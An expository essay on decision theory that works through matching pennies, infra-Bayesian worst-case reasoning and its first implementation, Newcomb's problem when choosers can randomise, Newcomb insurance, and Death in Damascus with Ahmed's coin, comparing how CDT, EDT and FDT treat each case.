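In matching pennies, the evader asks whether the predictor is more likely than not to show heads, and shows tails if the answer is yes. The predictor asks the same about the evader, and shows heads if the answer is yes. If the evader showed heads more than half the time, the predictor would always show heads, so the evader would always show tails, which is a contradiction. Assuming that the evader showed heads less than half the time leads to a contradiction in the same way. Both players must therefore show heads exactly half the time,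 as in the Nash equilibrium. The construction also gives equilibrium play in other games.

Each player is still a maximiser and is indifferent at equilibrium, and the randomness comes from the oracle. The evader is safe because the predictor can ask about the evader's probabilities but cannot learn which answer the oracle will give the evader. No computer could implement a reflective oracle exactly, so the result describes what ideal players could do and is not a method for a real evader.

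### Judging a policy by its worst case

The other repair is infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alex Appel presented in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). It is meant for agents that cannot describe their environment completely. Each hypothesis is a credal set, a set of probability distributions that the agent uses when it has no grounds for choosing among them. The set is closed and convex, so it contains every mixture of its members. Economists and statisticians already used such sets, and some philosophers have used them to repair CDT.

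For a single toss, a credal set is an interval, such as all probabilities of heads from 0.3 to 0.45. For a long sequence, it might contain every distribution in which the even bits are zero, with no restriction on the odd ones. Kosoy told Filan that a Bayesian agent could not leave the odd bits open, because averaging over the set would give a single distribution with definite predictions about them.

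The agent scores each policy by its lowest expected payoff over the credal set and chooses the policy with the highest score. Suppose the evader has no idea what the predictor will do, so q may be anything from 0 to 1. In the worst case, the predictor always guesses the side the evader favours, so the score is −|2p − 1|. Taking the minimum over q gives the score a peak at p = 1/2, whereas the Bayesian's expected payoff is a straight line in p. Tossing a fair coin is therefore strictly better than any other policy for this agent.

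If the interval runs from 0.3 to 0.45, the evader knows that the predictor is more likely to choose tails. It should therefore always show heads, which earns at least 0.1 of a penny a round on average. The coin is strictly best only when the interval extends to both sides of one half.

All this depends on the order of moves. We can treat the worst case as the choice of an imaginary opponent, usually called nature. The evader chooses p, nature sees p and chooses q, and then the coin lands. If nature chose first, the evader would respond to q and would again have no use for a coin. If nature could wait until the coin had landed, every p would score −1 and the evader would again be indifferent. The score −|2p − 1| is therefore correct for a predictor that has access to the policy but not to the draw.

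In a betting example from Gelb, a powerful predictor called Omega has two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance that the answer is yes. Omega asks one of them, and the other player may decline or bet on an answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. Bob, a Bayesian, thinks the bet is favourable and accepts. But Omega knows the true answers and how Bob would bet, so it asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob wins only if he would have been right on both questions, which happens a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, allows for every way Omega might choose its question, so she declines.

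However, Ingrid can do better than decline if she has a coin whose flips Omega cannot predict. If she answers by flipping it, she would be right half the time whichever question Omega asked, and would gain five cents on average.

An evader who never stopped considering every q possible would never profit from a predictor who always showed heads. Infra-Bayesian agents can avoid this by starting with several credal sets and a prior probability for each. One set might require that heads has a probability of at least 60% in every round, and an evader who came to rely on it would show tails. As the agent learns, updating each distribution in a credal set separately can make its later choices depart from its original plan. To prevent this, the theory attaches an extra number to each distribution, the expected payoff in the situations that the evidence has ruled out.

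### A first implementation

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) turned the theory into a working program for simple decisions. They were partly motivated by a theorem by Bell and colleagues that agents which learn the values of actions can settle only on ratifiable policies.

One test was a small version of Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent takes only the opaque box, or "one-boxes", with probability p. A predictor with accuracy α reads p and predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + 1 − α. The agent knows the payoffs and the accuracy, so its expected reward is

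10[p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + (1 − p).

Raising p, the probability of taking one box, from 0 to 1 changes the agent's expected payoff by 20α − 11, which is positive when the predictor's accuracy α is above 0.55. In the simulations, the agent correctly took both boxes below that accuracy and one box above it. With the $1,000 and $1,000,000 of the original problem, the switch would come at an accuracy of 0.5005.

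The worst-case rule did not affect this result, because the agent had only one model of its environment and knew it was correct. The agent one-boxed because the prediction depended on p in that model. A Bayesian agent with the same model would also one-box, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that EDT recommends one-boxing here too, though for what they consider the wrong reason.

They add in one sentence, without figures, that their approach behaves optimally in Death in Damascus, a relative of matching pennies in which Death predicts which of two cities a person will flee to. The claim is plausible. If the same kind of predictor played matching pennies, the evader's expected payoff would be −(2α − 1)(2p − 1)², which is highest at p = 1/2 for any accuracy α above one half. Again, the evader doesn't need pessimism to choose a fair coin, which is strictly best once its model makes the prediction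 depend on p.

Two other experiments tested the worst-case rule. In one, the agent chose between two slot machines whose chances of paying out could change every round. The first machine's chance was always between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second, which guaranteed it an average of at least 0.4. It would have chosen the second even if the first had paid more in every round so far, since an adversary could have arranged those payouts to tempt it. A Bayesian agent's choice depended on its prior, though a uniform prior would also have favoured the second machine.

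In the other experiment, one machine paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent had to learn which was which. In a risky world, the better machine also had a small chance of costing 1,000 units. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no probabilities to whether its world was safe or risky. The table gives the median total regret, measured against an agent that knew everything about its world.

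| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, correct prior | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, correct prior | 0.4 |

In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent had about a hundred times as much regret as the Bayesian agent because of its caution. The better machine gave 0.4 more reward per play on average, so choosing the worse machine 99 times adds up to a regret of 39.6.

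The result in mostly risky worlds is less impressive than it looks, because the Bayesian that failed had an extremely wrong prior. The reported figures imply that the trap went off about once in a hundred plays of the better machine. At that rate, a Bayesian that knew which machine was better would avoid that machine if it thought the chance of a risky world was above 4%. Aryal and colleagues tested only priors of 1% and 99%, so they did not show that an ordinary cautious prior would have failed. They also note that their program handles only small problems that don't involve a sequence of connected decisions, and that its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

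### How much the worst case guarantees

Matolcsi, who studied the theory under Kosoy's mentorship, concluded that its guarantees for learning agents were still weak. They limit an agent's regret under each of its hypotheses, on the assumption that nature is as harmful as the hypothesis allows. They provide little information about what the agent does when nature is less harmful.

In his example, an agent has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand, and it expects everything it cannot explain to go badly. Rain fits this expectation. If the sun comes out, nature may be trying to trick the agent into touching the stove, so the agent keeps its hand away. But if it then finds a coin in its pocket, the good luck may outweigh the harm of a burn. A hostile nature would never give the agent more than a burn could take away, so none of the agent's hypotheses covers the situation, and the guarantee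 no longer prevents it from touching the stove.

Matolcsi did find an improvement over ordinary learning theory. Suppose something bad happens on every day whose number is square-free, meaning not divisible by any square above 1. These are about 61% of days. An agent may have no hypothesis that describes this pattern, but it may have one under which nothing bad happens on multiples of 4 or 9, which leaves 67% of days open. An adversarial nature bound by that rule would give up only about 6% of days by following the square-free pattern, and would do so if the pattern led the agent into a serious mistake. An agent with low regret under the rule must therefore be prepared for the pattern. Matolcsi thought this direction was promising but did not know how detailed the hypotheses would have to be in practice.

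A respondent to Matolcsi's post argued that an agent might touch the stove because it is exploring, as early chemists did when they handled dangerous substances. Matolcsi answered that his agent had already been burned many times, and that the weather should not make it forget. The respondent then suggested a stricter standard that would rule out such behaviour, found it inconsistent, and tentatively concluded that an infra-Bayesian agent may sometimes have to touch the stove.

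In the same discussion, the commenter who replied guessed that a stricter standard might work if the agent could randomise in a way that nature could never observe, but thought this might stop the theory from handling problems like Newcomb's, or at least complicate it. Some versions of infra-Bayesianism treat a random number generator as part of the environment, which nature may bias or read in advance. An evader then needs a hypothesis that its coin is fair and secret before the coin can protect it. Aryal and colleagues assume this secrecy in their model of Newcomb's problem, where the prediction depends on p but not on the draw. Even with an accuracy of 1, their predictor would be right only half the time about an agent that tossed a fair coin.

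## Newcomb's problem when the chooser can toss a coin

If the predictor cannot foresee how a coin will land, Newcomb's problem needs an extra rule for choosers who toss one to decide between taking one box and taking both. Whether tossing the coin is a good idea depends on that rule.

Let p be the probability that the chooser takes only the opaque box, and f the probability that the predictor has put $1,000,000 in it. The chooser takes the opaque box in any case, and adds the transparent one, with its $1,000, with probability 1 − p. The expected payoff is therefore

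1,000,000f + 1,000(1 − p).

Followers of CDT treat f as fixed, so they choose p = 0 whatever the rule. Followers of EDT treat their choice of p as evidence about f, so they need to know how f depends on p.

### Rules for filling the box

Nozick specified in a note to his 1969 paper that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone it expects to randomise. If it always recognises randomisers, a chooser who takes one box with probability 0.99 gets $10 on average, while one who is certain to take one box gets $1,000,000.

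The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested a milder rule in a 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, and repeated it in a 2013 book. The predictor fills the box with probability p, so f = p and the expected payoff is 1,000 + 999,000p. This is highest at p = 1, so EDT still recommends one box. CDT still recommends two, so the coin makes no difference to the dispute. Aryal and colleagues' predictor follows the same rule when its accuracy is 1.

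A reader objected that the predictor could not always be right about a chooser who tosses a coin. Aaronson agreed, but answered that the predictor only needs to make the payoff depend on p in this way. Such a predictor is less accurate than one that always guesses the more likely choice. Against a chooser with p = 0.8, it is right 68% of the time instead of 80%.

The expected payoff is the same if the predictor knows how the coin will land and fills the box exactly when it will land on "one box". Leslie (1991) imagined such a case, with a chooser who had faced the boxes twenty thousand times, often choosing as randomly as possible, and a predictor who had been right every time.

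A coin helps if the predictor knows the chooser's probability p of taking only the opaque box, cannot see the draw, and fills that box whenever p is above one half. The forum post *Cheating Omega* describes a chooser who flips two coins and takes both boxes only if both land tails. The predictor's best guess is one box, so it fills the opaque box, and the chooser expects $1,000,250. With p = 0.51, the expected payoff rises to $1,000,490, and the predictor is right only 51% of the time. There is no best p, because lowering it closer to one half always raises the expected payoff, but the gain over always taking one box stays below $500.

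| When the predictor fills the box | Expected payoff at p = 0 | At p = 0.51 | At p = 1 | Best p for EDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never for randomisers | $1,000 | $490 | $1,000,000 | 1 |
| With probability p | $1,000 | $510,490 | $1,000,000 | 1 |
| When the coin will say "one box" | $1,000 | $510,490 | $1,000,000 | 1 |
| Whenever p is above 1/2 | $1,000 | $1,000,490 | $1,000,000 | just above 1/2 |

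*Cheating Omega* goes too far in concluding that an unpredictable coin removes what is special about Newcomb's problem, because the chooser still has to act on the result. If the result is "one box", taking both would still add $1,000, so a follower of CDT would take both. A predictor that foresaw this would treat the chooser as certain to take both boxes and leave the opaque box empty.

### What choosers can infer from their own mix

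The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, objects that Nozick's rule has no motivation. People often randomise in games, and he compares the rule to leaving the box empty for anyone whose deliberations involve logarithms. The rule does stop choosers from profiting as they do in the last row of the table, but so does Aaronson's rule, which doesn't punish a particular way of deciding.

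Allowing coins creates a different difficulty. Neal supposes that half of the participants take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the two groups apart perfectly but cannot foresee any draw, so it predicts one box for everyone in the first group and two boxes for everyone in the second. Since 80% of one-boxers come from the first group and 80% of two-boxers from the second, the predictor is correct for 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers.

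An outside observer who sees someone take one box should therefore be 80% confident that the predictor foresaw it. But participants who know they belong to the first group can be certain that the predictor expected one box and filled it. They therefore know that the prediction was right if their coin lands on "one box" and wrong if it lands on "two boxes". Their overall confidence in the prediction is still 80%, but they learn nothing about the money from the toss.

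The usual evidential argument for one-boxing requires the act to be evidence about the prediction, even given everything else the chooser knows. Here, once participants take their own mix as given, the act is no further evidence about the prediction, so EDT also favours taking both boxes. The mix is still strong evidence, since participants who one-box with probability 0.8 expect $1,000,200 and those who do so with probability 0.2 expect $800. An evidentialist can therefore recommend choosing the 0.8 mix and following the coin, but only by applying EDT to the choice of policy rather than to the act after the toss.

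### Taking both boxes from an ordinary predictor

In his main argument for CDT, which doesn't involve coins, Neal imagines a predictor that sorts people into categories by ordinary facts about them and predicts their choices from how others in the same category have chosen before. One of his examples is a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in their churches, their food and the books they have read. The predictor uses some difference of this kind to reach 80% accuracy. Such a predictor would be expensive and ethically dubious, but it would need no new technology. At that accuracy EDT recommends taking one box, so it disagrees with CDT.

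Neal would take both boxes. The participants' backgrounds influenced both their choices and the predictions, but their choices did not influence the predictions. He argues that participants who knew exactly how these influences worked would clearly do better by taking both boxes. Since this is true whatever the influences are, he thinks participants who don't know them would also do better by taking both.

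He also describes an impersonal version, in which the predictor makes one prediction for everybody. It fills the opaque box for every participant if most people in the population would take one box, and for none otherwise. Participants who see themselves as typical still have evidential reason to take one box. But either everybody finds $1 million or nobody does, so those who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than those who take one.

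When the predictor judges people individually, one-boxers end up richer. At 80% accuracy they average $800,000, and two-boxers average $201,000. In *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'* (2012), Ahmed and Price defend the argument that EDT is better because its followers can foresee this difference. Schwarz's *Why ain'cha rich?* explains the standard reply, which is that one-boxers do better but not because they choose better. In a dialogue in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, the two-boxer complains that the comparison is unfair because the two groups had different opportunities, since most of the one-boxers were choosing in front of a full box.

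Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, adds that for almost any two theories there are cases in which one does better on average, and describes a case with several choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that authors often say one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He proposes comparing what would happen if a whole population had to follow each theory. In Neal's town, the result would depend on when people adopted EDT. If everybody adopted it before the predictor collected its data, the predictor would learn to expect one-boxing and fill the boxes. If they adopted it afterwards, each person would give up $1,000 for nothing.

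Ahmed has a more direct answer to the argument that both boxes are best under every possible set of influences. He was responding to Pollock, who imagined a predictor that bases its prediction on a gene. Pollock argued that people who learned which variant they had would take both boxes whichever it was, so they should also take both without learning it. Ahmed replied that people's choices are evidence about what is in the opaque box only until they learn their variant. It can therefore be rational to take one box before learning it and both afterwards, and anyone who denies that this change in evidence matters has already assumed that EDT is wrong.

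Ahmed's position is consistent, but it has the odd consequence that a follower of EDT should sometimes refuse the test even if it is free. Suppose the two variants are equally common, the predictor is 90% accurate, and agreeing to the test is not itself evidence about the gene. People who take the test and then both boxes average $501,000, but a follower of EDT expects $900,000 by taking one box untested. A causalist will see refusing the test as wilful ignorance, while an evidentialist can reply that the test would lead to a choice with worse prospects. Neal's town shows that the two theories can conflict in a realistic situation, although Ahmed had called Newcomb's problem science fiction. But Neal's case for taking both boxes still depends on a principle that evidentialists reject.

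FDT is harder to apply here because the predictor does not run the participants' decision procedures. Neal points out that if FDT recommends taking both boxes, its followers end up no richer than followers of CDT. FDT might instead recommend taking one box because earlier participants used the same procedure, but then choosers would have to imagine those people's past choices changing along with their own.

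### Several unreliable simulations

Neal argues that a predictor could be right 99.99% of the time only by simulating each participant's thoughts in detail. If such a simulation is conscious, choosers cannot tell whether they are the real participant or the simulated one. Taking one box costs the real participant $1,000, but when the simulated participant does it, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in that box. Choosers therefore gain an average of $499,500 by taking one box if they think the two possibilities are equally likely and want the real participant to get the money either way. CDT and EDT then both favour taking one box, as Aaronson had also argued in 2005.

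Now suppose that participants can randomise, and that the simulation reproduces their probabilities but not their actual draws. A single simulation takes one box with probability p, so the predictor fills the box with probability p, exactly as under Aaronson's rule. Neal considers a predictor that runs three simulations and goes with the majority. The probability that it fills the box is then

f = 3p²(1 − p) + p³.

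The expected payoff is highest at p ≈ 0.99983, which means taking both boxes about once in 6,000 times. The chance of an extra $1,000 is 1 − p, but the participant loses the million only if at least two simulations take both boxes. The probability of that is about 3(1 − p)², which is much smaller than 1 − p when 1 − p is small. At this p, the extra money is worth 16.7 cents on average and the risk of losing the million reduces the expected payoff by 8.3 cents, so the participant gains about eight cents compared with always taking one box.

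More simulations would make randomising more profitable. With 101, a participant could take both boxes about three times in ten and gain about $287. As the number grows, the majority becomes almost certain to show whether p is above one half, and the gain approaches the $500 limit in *Cheating Omega*. These gains depend on each simulation making its own draw. If every simulation reproduced the participant's coin correctly, randomising would gain nothing.

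Neal also checks whether choosers would want to randomise while deliberating, when they may be the real participant or any of the three simulations. If everyone else takes one box with probability p, the expected advantage of taking one box over two is

−(1/4)(1,000) + (3/4)(2p(1 − p))(1,000,000).

The first term is the loss of $1,000 if the chooser is real. The second is the gain if the chooser is a simulation and the other two simulations disagree, so that its choice decides the majority. The total is zero at the p that maximises the payoff. If p is slightly higher, two boxes look better, and if it is slightly lower, one box looks better, so the mix is stable. Always taking one box is not stable, because the other simulations would then never disagree.

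But always taking both boxes is stable too. At p = 0 the other simulations never disagree either, the formula gives −$250, and every copy has a reason to keep taking both boxes, even though the payoff is only $1,000. To avoid this, followers of CDT need another principle to choose among stable answers. For another problem, Neal suggests picking the stable answer with the highest expected payoff, which would also work here.

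### Newcomb insurance

Causalists often say that one-boxers could have done better by taking both boxes. According to a review of Ahmed's 2014 book, *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed thinks this argument assumes that an option is irrational if the chooser knows that some identifiable alternative would have left them better off. He argues that anyone who accepts this principle for single choices must also accept it for sequences of choices, and that CDT then violates it.

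His example is the Newcomb insurance problem. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected one box and nothing if it expected two, and the transparent box is empty. After choosing, but before opening anything, the participant must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

| Plan | Total if the predictor expected one box | Total if it expected two |
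|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Take both, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Take both, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

If the predictor is 80% accurate, betting "right" gains $5 on average, so a follower of CDT who has already chosen how many boxes to take will bet "right". But whatever the prediction was, taking one box and betting "right" is $50 worse than taking both and betting "wrong", and taking both and betting "right" is $50 worse than taking one and betting "wrong". EDT recommends taking one box and betting "right", which has an expected total of $85, so its followers could have done better too. Ahmed argues that the complaint that an agent could have done better therefore gives no reason to prefer CDT.

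Neal replies by considering someone who uses CDT to choose a whole plan. Only the two plans that end with betting "wrong" remain. Taking one box gives a sure $75, and taking both is better only if the predictor probably expected one box. Participants who lean towards taking both boxes come to think that the predictor foresaw this, which makes taking one look better. When they lean towards one box, taking both looks better again. Their preference keeps reversing, as the evader's does in a single round of matching pennies.

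Even if nobody may toss a coin, a participant can end up randomising just by following CDT. In Neal's set-up, a display shows the participant's current choice and a button changes it. A bell rings when ten minutes remain, but the participant cannot tell exactly when time will run out. They press the button each time their beliefs shift, and end up spending about half the time on each choice. Whichever choice is showing at the end becomes final, so the result is random from their point of view. A ban on randomising would therefore amount to a ban on CDT. If the transparent box held $40, they would spend only a sixth of the time on one-boxing.

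If the predictor cannot foresee the final button presses, the problem is inconsistent. Participants keep switching only while they think the two predictions are about equally likely. A prediction independent of the final choice is then right half the time, but the bet requires an accuracy above 75%. Neal concludes that no ordinary predictor could set up the problem. If the predictor instead uses a nearly perfect simulation, he finds that both theories recommend taking one box and betting "right".

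Participants who work backwards would not keep pressing the button. They foresee that they will bet "right" and compare only the two plans that end that way. It looks best to them to match whichever prediction they first think more likely, and deciding to match it makes them more confident. Neal doubts that they would keep to this decision after further reflection, since it depends on a first impression. His conclusion therefore applies to people who choose whole plans, and it assumes that their button presses are hard to predict.

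The penny-matching experiments cast some doubt on that last assumption, and so does a test that Aaronson describes in *PHYS771 Lecture 18*. He asked students to type either of two letters repeatedly, at random, while a simple program guessed the next one. The program was right 70% to 80% of the time for most students, but only 50% of the time for one, who said he "just used his free will". The 70% to 80% range is close to the accuracy Ahmed's bet requires, but the program could use each student's earlier keystrokes, while the predictor in Newcomb insurance must predict before the first button press.

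## Death in Damascus and a coin that Death cannot predict

In Newcomb's problem, followers of CDT can ignore the prediction because taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever was predicted. The prediction matters to them in Death in Damascus, where the agent survives only by being somewhere the predictor did not expect. The case is a single round of matching pennies with very high stakes, and philosophers have used it to ask whether the agent should pay for a coin whose outcome the predictor cannot foresee.

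### The appointment

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, took the case from an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo that night, and Death finds him there the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. *Death in Damascus*, an online note that quotes the passage, traces it to a version from Somerset Maugham's play *Sheppey* that also appears at the front of John O'Hara's novel *Appointment in Samarra*.

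Gibbard and Harper then supposed that the man knows how Death works. Death has an appointment book that names a city for each person, and the person dies if and only if they are in that city on the appointed day. The entries are made weeks in advance, based on highly reliable predictions.

The traveller is the evader and Death is the predictor. The traveller survives if he and Death are in different cities. Suppose that survival is worth $1,000 to him and dying is worth nothing, and let d be his credence, or degree of belief, that Death will be in Damascus. Under CDT, staying in Damascus is worth 1,000(1 − d) and going to Aleppo is worth 1,000d.

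But d changes as the traveller makes up his mind. Once he is sure he will stay, he expects the book to say Damascus, so Aleppo looks better, and the reverse happens if he is sure he will go. Each choice, once made, is evidence that the other would have been better, so neither is ratifiable. Philosophers call this decision instability. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, reports that Gibbard and Harper blamed the instability on the oddity of the case, not on CDT. As Plommer points out, this is little help to someone who has to decide what to do.

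### When fleeing costs a dollar

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) analysed a version in which Death is a perfect predictor and going to Aleppo costs $1. Staying is still worth 1,000(1 − d), but fleeing is now worth 1,000d − 1.

Suppose the traveller starts out 90% sure that he will stay. Staying is then worth $100 and fleeing $899. Many causalists would tell him not to leave yet, because the result of this calculation is new evidence about what he will do. If he expects to act on his calculations, he is now more likely to flee than he thought, so Death is more likely to be in Aleppo. *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) describes this process, which goes back to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, in four steps.

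1. Work out the expected value of each option from current beliefs.
2. Become more confident of taking the better option.
3. Adjust beliefs about Death's location to match.
4. Repeat until nothing changes.

The process stops at d = 0.5005, where both options are worth the same. Since Death is never wrong, the traveller is then also 50.05% confident that he will stay. This is a deliberational equilibrium, a set of beliefs that further thought would not change.

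The result of deliberation differs from the equilibrium of a game against Death. If Death gained equally from a meeting in either city, the traveller would have to visit each half the time to stop Death from favouring one. The cost of fleeing would affect only Death's mix, and Death would go to Damascus with probability 0.5005. When the traveller deliberates, he ends up with Death's mix instead of the even one, because he expects Death to be wherever he is.

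A follower of EDT or FDT stays in Damascus. Death will be waiting in either city, so fleeing only wastes a dollar. A follower of CDT may end up paying the dollar to flee to Aleppo and dying there.

### Ahmed's coin

Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" (2014) adds a merchant who sells the result of a fair coin toss for a small fee. If the traveller buys the result, he goes to Aleppo on heads and stays in Damascus on tails. Death can foresee whether he will buy it, but not how the coin will land. If he doesn't buy it, Death predicts his destination as reliably as before. Going to Aleppo is free in this version.

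The table uses a fee of $1. The last column gives the values under CDT for a traveller who thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city.

| Choice | Survival, perfect Death | Survival, Death right 99% of the time | Value under CDT at even credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 1% | $500 |
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1% | $500 |
| Buy the coin | 50% | 50% | $499 |

Tossing the coin raises the traveller's chance of survival from almost nothing to one half, yet under CDT it is worth a dollar less than going straight to either city. A traveller who follows CDT treats Death's location as fixed and sees an even chance of avoiding Death by going straight to either city. Tossing the coin gives him the same chance but costs a dollar.

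No other credence makes CDT favour the coin. Under CDT the values of the two cities always add up to $1,000, so the better one is worth at least $500. The coin is worth $499, which is their average minus the $1 fee. Lu accepts this part of Ahmed's argument in *On Dicing with Death*, an undergraduate dissertation that defends CDT. A Bayesian evader in matching pennies had no use for a coin for the same reason.

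Ahmed thought it obvious that the traveller should buy the coin, and concluded that CDT is false.

### Why EDT and FDT recommend the coin

For a follower of EDT, deciding to go to either city without the coin is strong evidence that Death will be there. If Death predicts perfectly, each city is worth nothing and the coin is worth $499. The traveller should buy the coin at any price below $500. If Death is right 99% of the time, each city is worth $10, and the highest acceptable price falls to $490.

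Levinstein and Soares agree with this advice but think that EDT gives it for the wrong reason. They illustrate the problem with a blackmail letter. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and writes to her only if either there are no termites and she will pay $1,000 on receiving the letter, or there are termites and she won't pay. The letter explains all this.

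Once she has the letter, paying is strong evidence that the house is sound, so EDT recommends paying. But paying has no effect on the termites. A homeowner who always pays has termites just as often as one who never pays, and she gets the letter when her house is sound.

FDT recommends buying the coin from the merchant and refusing to pay the blackmailer. Under FDT, Death's prediction depends on the output of the traveller's decision procedure. If the output were "Aleppo", Death would be in Aleppo. If it were "buy the coin", Death would foresee the purchase but could only guess at the destination, so the traveller would survive half the time. The homeowner's procedure affects whether she gets a letter but not whether she has termites, so under FDT paying is $1,000 worse whether or not the rumour is true.

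Soares and Levinstein (2017) conceded, in the conference version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, that some other form of CDT might recommend the coin, so they offered a further case meant to count against every standard form. The traveller can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If he dies on Olympus, he gets a conversation with the gods that he values at $1,501.

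| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Olympus is worse than both cities wherever Death is. Weatherson regards CDT as a family of theories that all endorse choosing an option if it is better whatever the prediction was, so none of them can recommend climbing Olympus. A follower of EDT or FDT climbs, expects to meet Death there, and ends up $500 better off. The example is unlikely to persuade anyone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because they have already accepted the reasoning that rules out Olympus.

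A difficulty for FDT is that its advice depends on how Death makes his predictions, which the story leaves out. Levinstein and Soares say that Death needn't run a copy of the traveller's mind, since the entry in a reliable appointment book also depends on what the traveller's procedure would output. But they say that a follower of FDT should take both boxes if Newcomb's predictor goes only by eye colour, even if eye colour predicts choices 99% of the time. They admit that nobody has a full theory of what would follow if a procedure gave an output it doesn't actually give, or of when two procedures are similar enough to count as the same.

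*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a post on the Alignment Forum, tries to do without such a theory. Its agent follows CDT unless it finds, by ordinary testing, a match between its own decision process and something else in the world that it can exploit. This agent would buy the coin if it had good evidence that Death simulates travellers, but would follow CDT if Death based its predictions on their genes. The post also argues that a follower of CDT can't learn to treat a reliable predictor's output as correlated with their own choice, however often they watch it succeed, a weakness that a seller who predicts buyers can use to make money.

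### Randomising without the merchant

Harper proposed a causalist answer in 1986. On his view, only the mixed strategy that matches the deliberational equilibrium is permissible, so the traveller should perform a mixed act, letting chance send him to each city with probability one half. The traveller, in a phrase that Lu quotes, "will have reasoned himself into becoming a chance device". If he can do this for free, he has no reason to pay the merchant. Lu adds that the traveller could toss the penny he was going to pay with.

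Harper's traveller survives half the time only because Harper assumed that Death can foresee the mixed strategy but not its outcome. In this report's terms, Death has access to the policy but not to the draw. Ahmed's Death has access to every draw except the merchant's. A traveller who tossed his own penny against that Death would die, so Harper solved an easier problem than Ahmed's.

Frank Arntzenius (2008) wanted to spare the traveller foreseeable regret. He followed Skyrms's model of deliberation and let it end in a mixed decision, which the traveller would supposedly have no reason to revise. According to Levinstein and Soares, Arntzenius thought that CDT settles only what the traveller should believe about his own choice, not which choice is rational.

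James Joyce (2012) reached the same equilibrium from a requirement on beliefs. A traveller who regards himself as rational can't consistently expect to choose the option he currently judges to be worse. He should therefore keep adjusting his beliefs until the two cities look equally good. Joyce held that the traveller may then go to either city or randomise between them. He still may not buy the coin, because each city is worth $500 at equilibrium and the coin is worth $499. Joyce's account explains how a follower of CDT can stop deliberating, but this traveller still dies unless Death makes a mistake.

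### The wrong average

Plommer argues that Arntzenius and Joyce both miscalculated the value of a mixed decision. They took it to be the average of the values of the acts in it, and he uses a bet on pets to show how this can go wrong. An animal shelter will send two brothers, Tom and Tim, who are both cats or both dogs with equal probability. A $100 bet that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is a bet that he is a dog. But if you must bet on "dog" when Tom is a cat and on "cat" when Tom is a dog, you will always lose, even though each bet is fair on its own.

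A traveller who randomises when Death has access to the draw follows the same kind of rule. Suppose he has settled on a 50–50 mix.

| | Death knows only the probabilities | Death also knows the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out the even mix | $500 | $0 |
| Go straight to one city instead | $500 | $500 |

If Death knows only the probabilities, the traveller has no reason to abandon the mix, since no alternative is better. If Death also knows the draw, the traveller is certain to die if he carries out the mix. But he still thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so under CDT going straight to one of them seems to give him an even chance of surviving.

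The same is true of every other mix. Plommer also calculates what the traveller would gain by switching from one mix to another, assuming that raising the probability of staying never turns a stay into a departure. Changing that probability from 0.5 to 0.6 would then change his destination one time in ten. He would escape Death only in those cases, so the new mix would be worth $100. A larger change would gain him more, so he would most like to switch to a definite choice of city, but once he had made that choice he would want to reverse it.

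Plommer concludes that nothing is ratifiable against a predictor who foresees the final act, so ratifiability can't be a condition of rational choice. He tentatively accepts Joyce's account of what the traveller should believe but rejects the claim that any mixed act is permissible.

### Being undecided and tossing a coin

A traveller at equilibrium is undecided. His credence of one half that he will stay is a belief about what he will do, and something other than his reasons will have to break the tie. Tossing a coin, by contrast, is something he decides to do. Death can be better at predicting the result of one than the other, even when the probabilities are the same. Schwarz's *Dicing with death* separates four cases, whose average payoffs are given below, assuming survival is worth $1,000 and the fee is $1.

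| What Death can foresee | Undecided follower of CDT | Follower of EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how the tie breaks | $500 | $499 |
| The coin only | $500 | $0 |
| How the tie breaks only | $0 | $499 |
| Both | $0 | $0 |

CDT does better in the first two rows. This comparison assumes that a follower of EDT can't choose to stay undecided, which would be free and just as safe as a coin that Death can't predict. Ahmed's case is the third row, where EDT does better.

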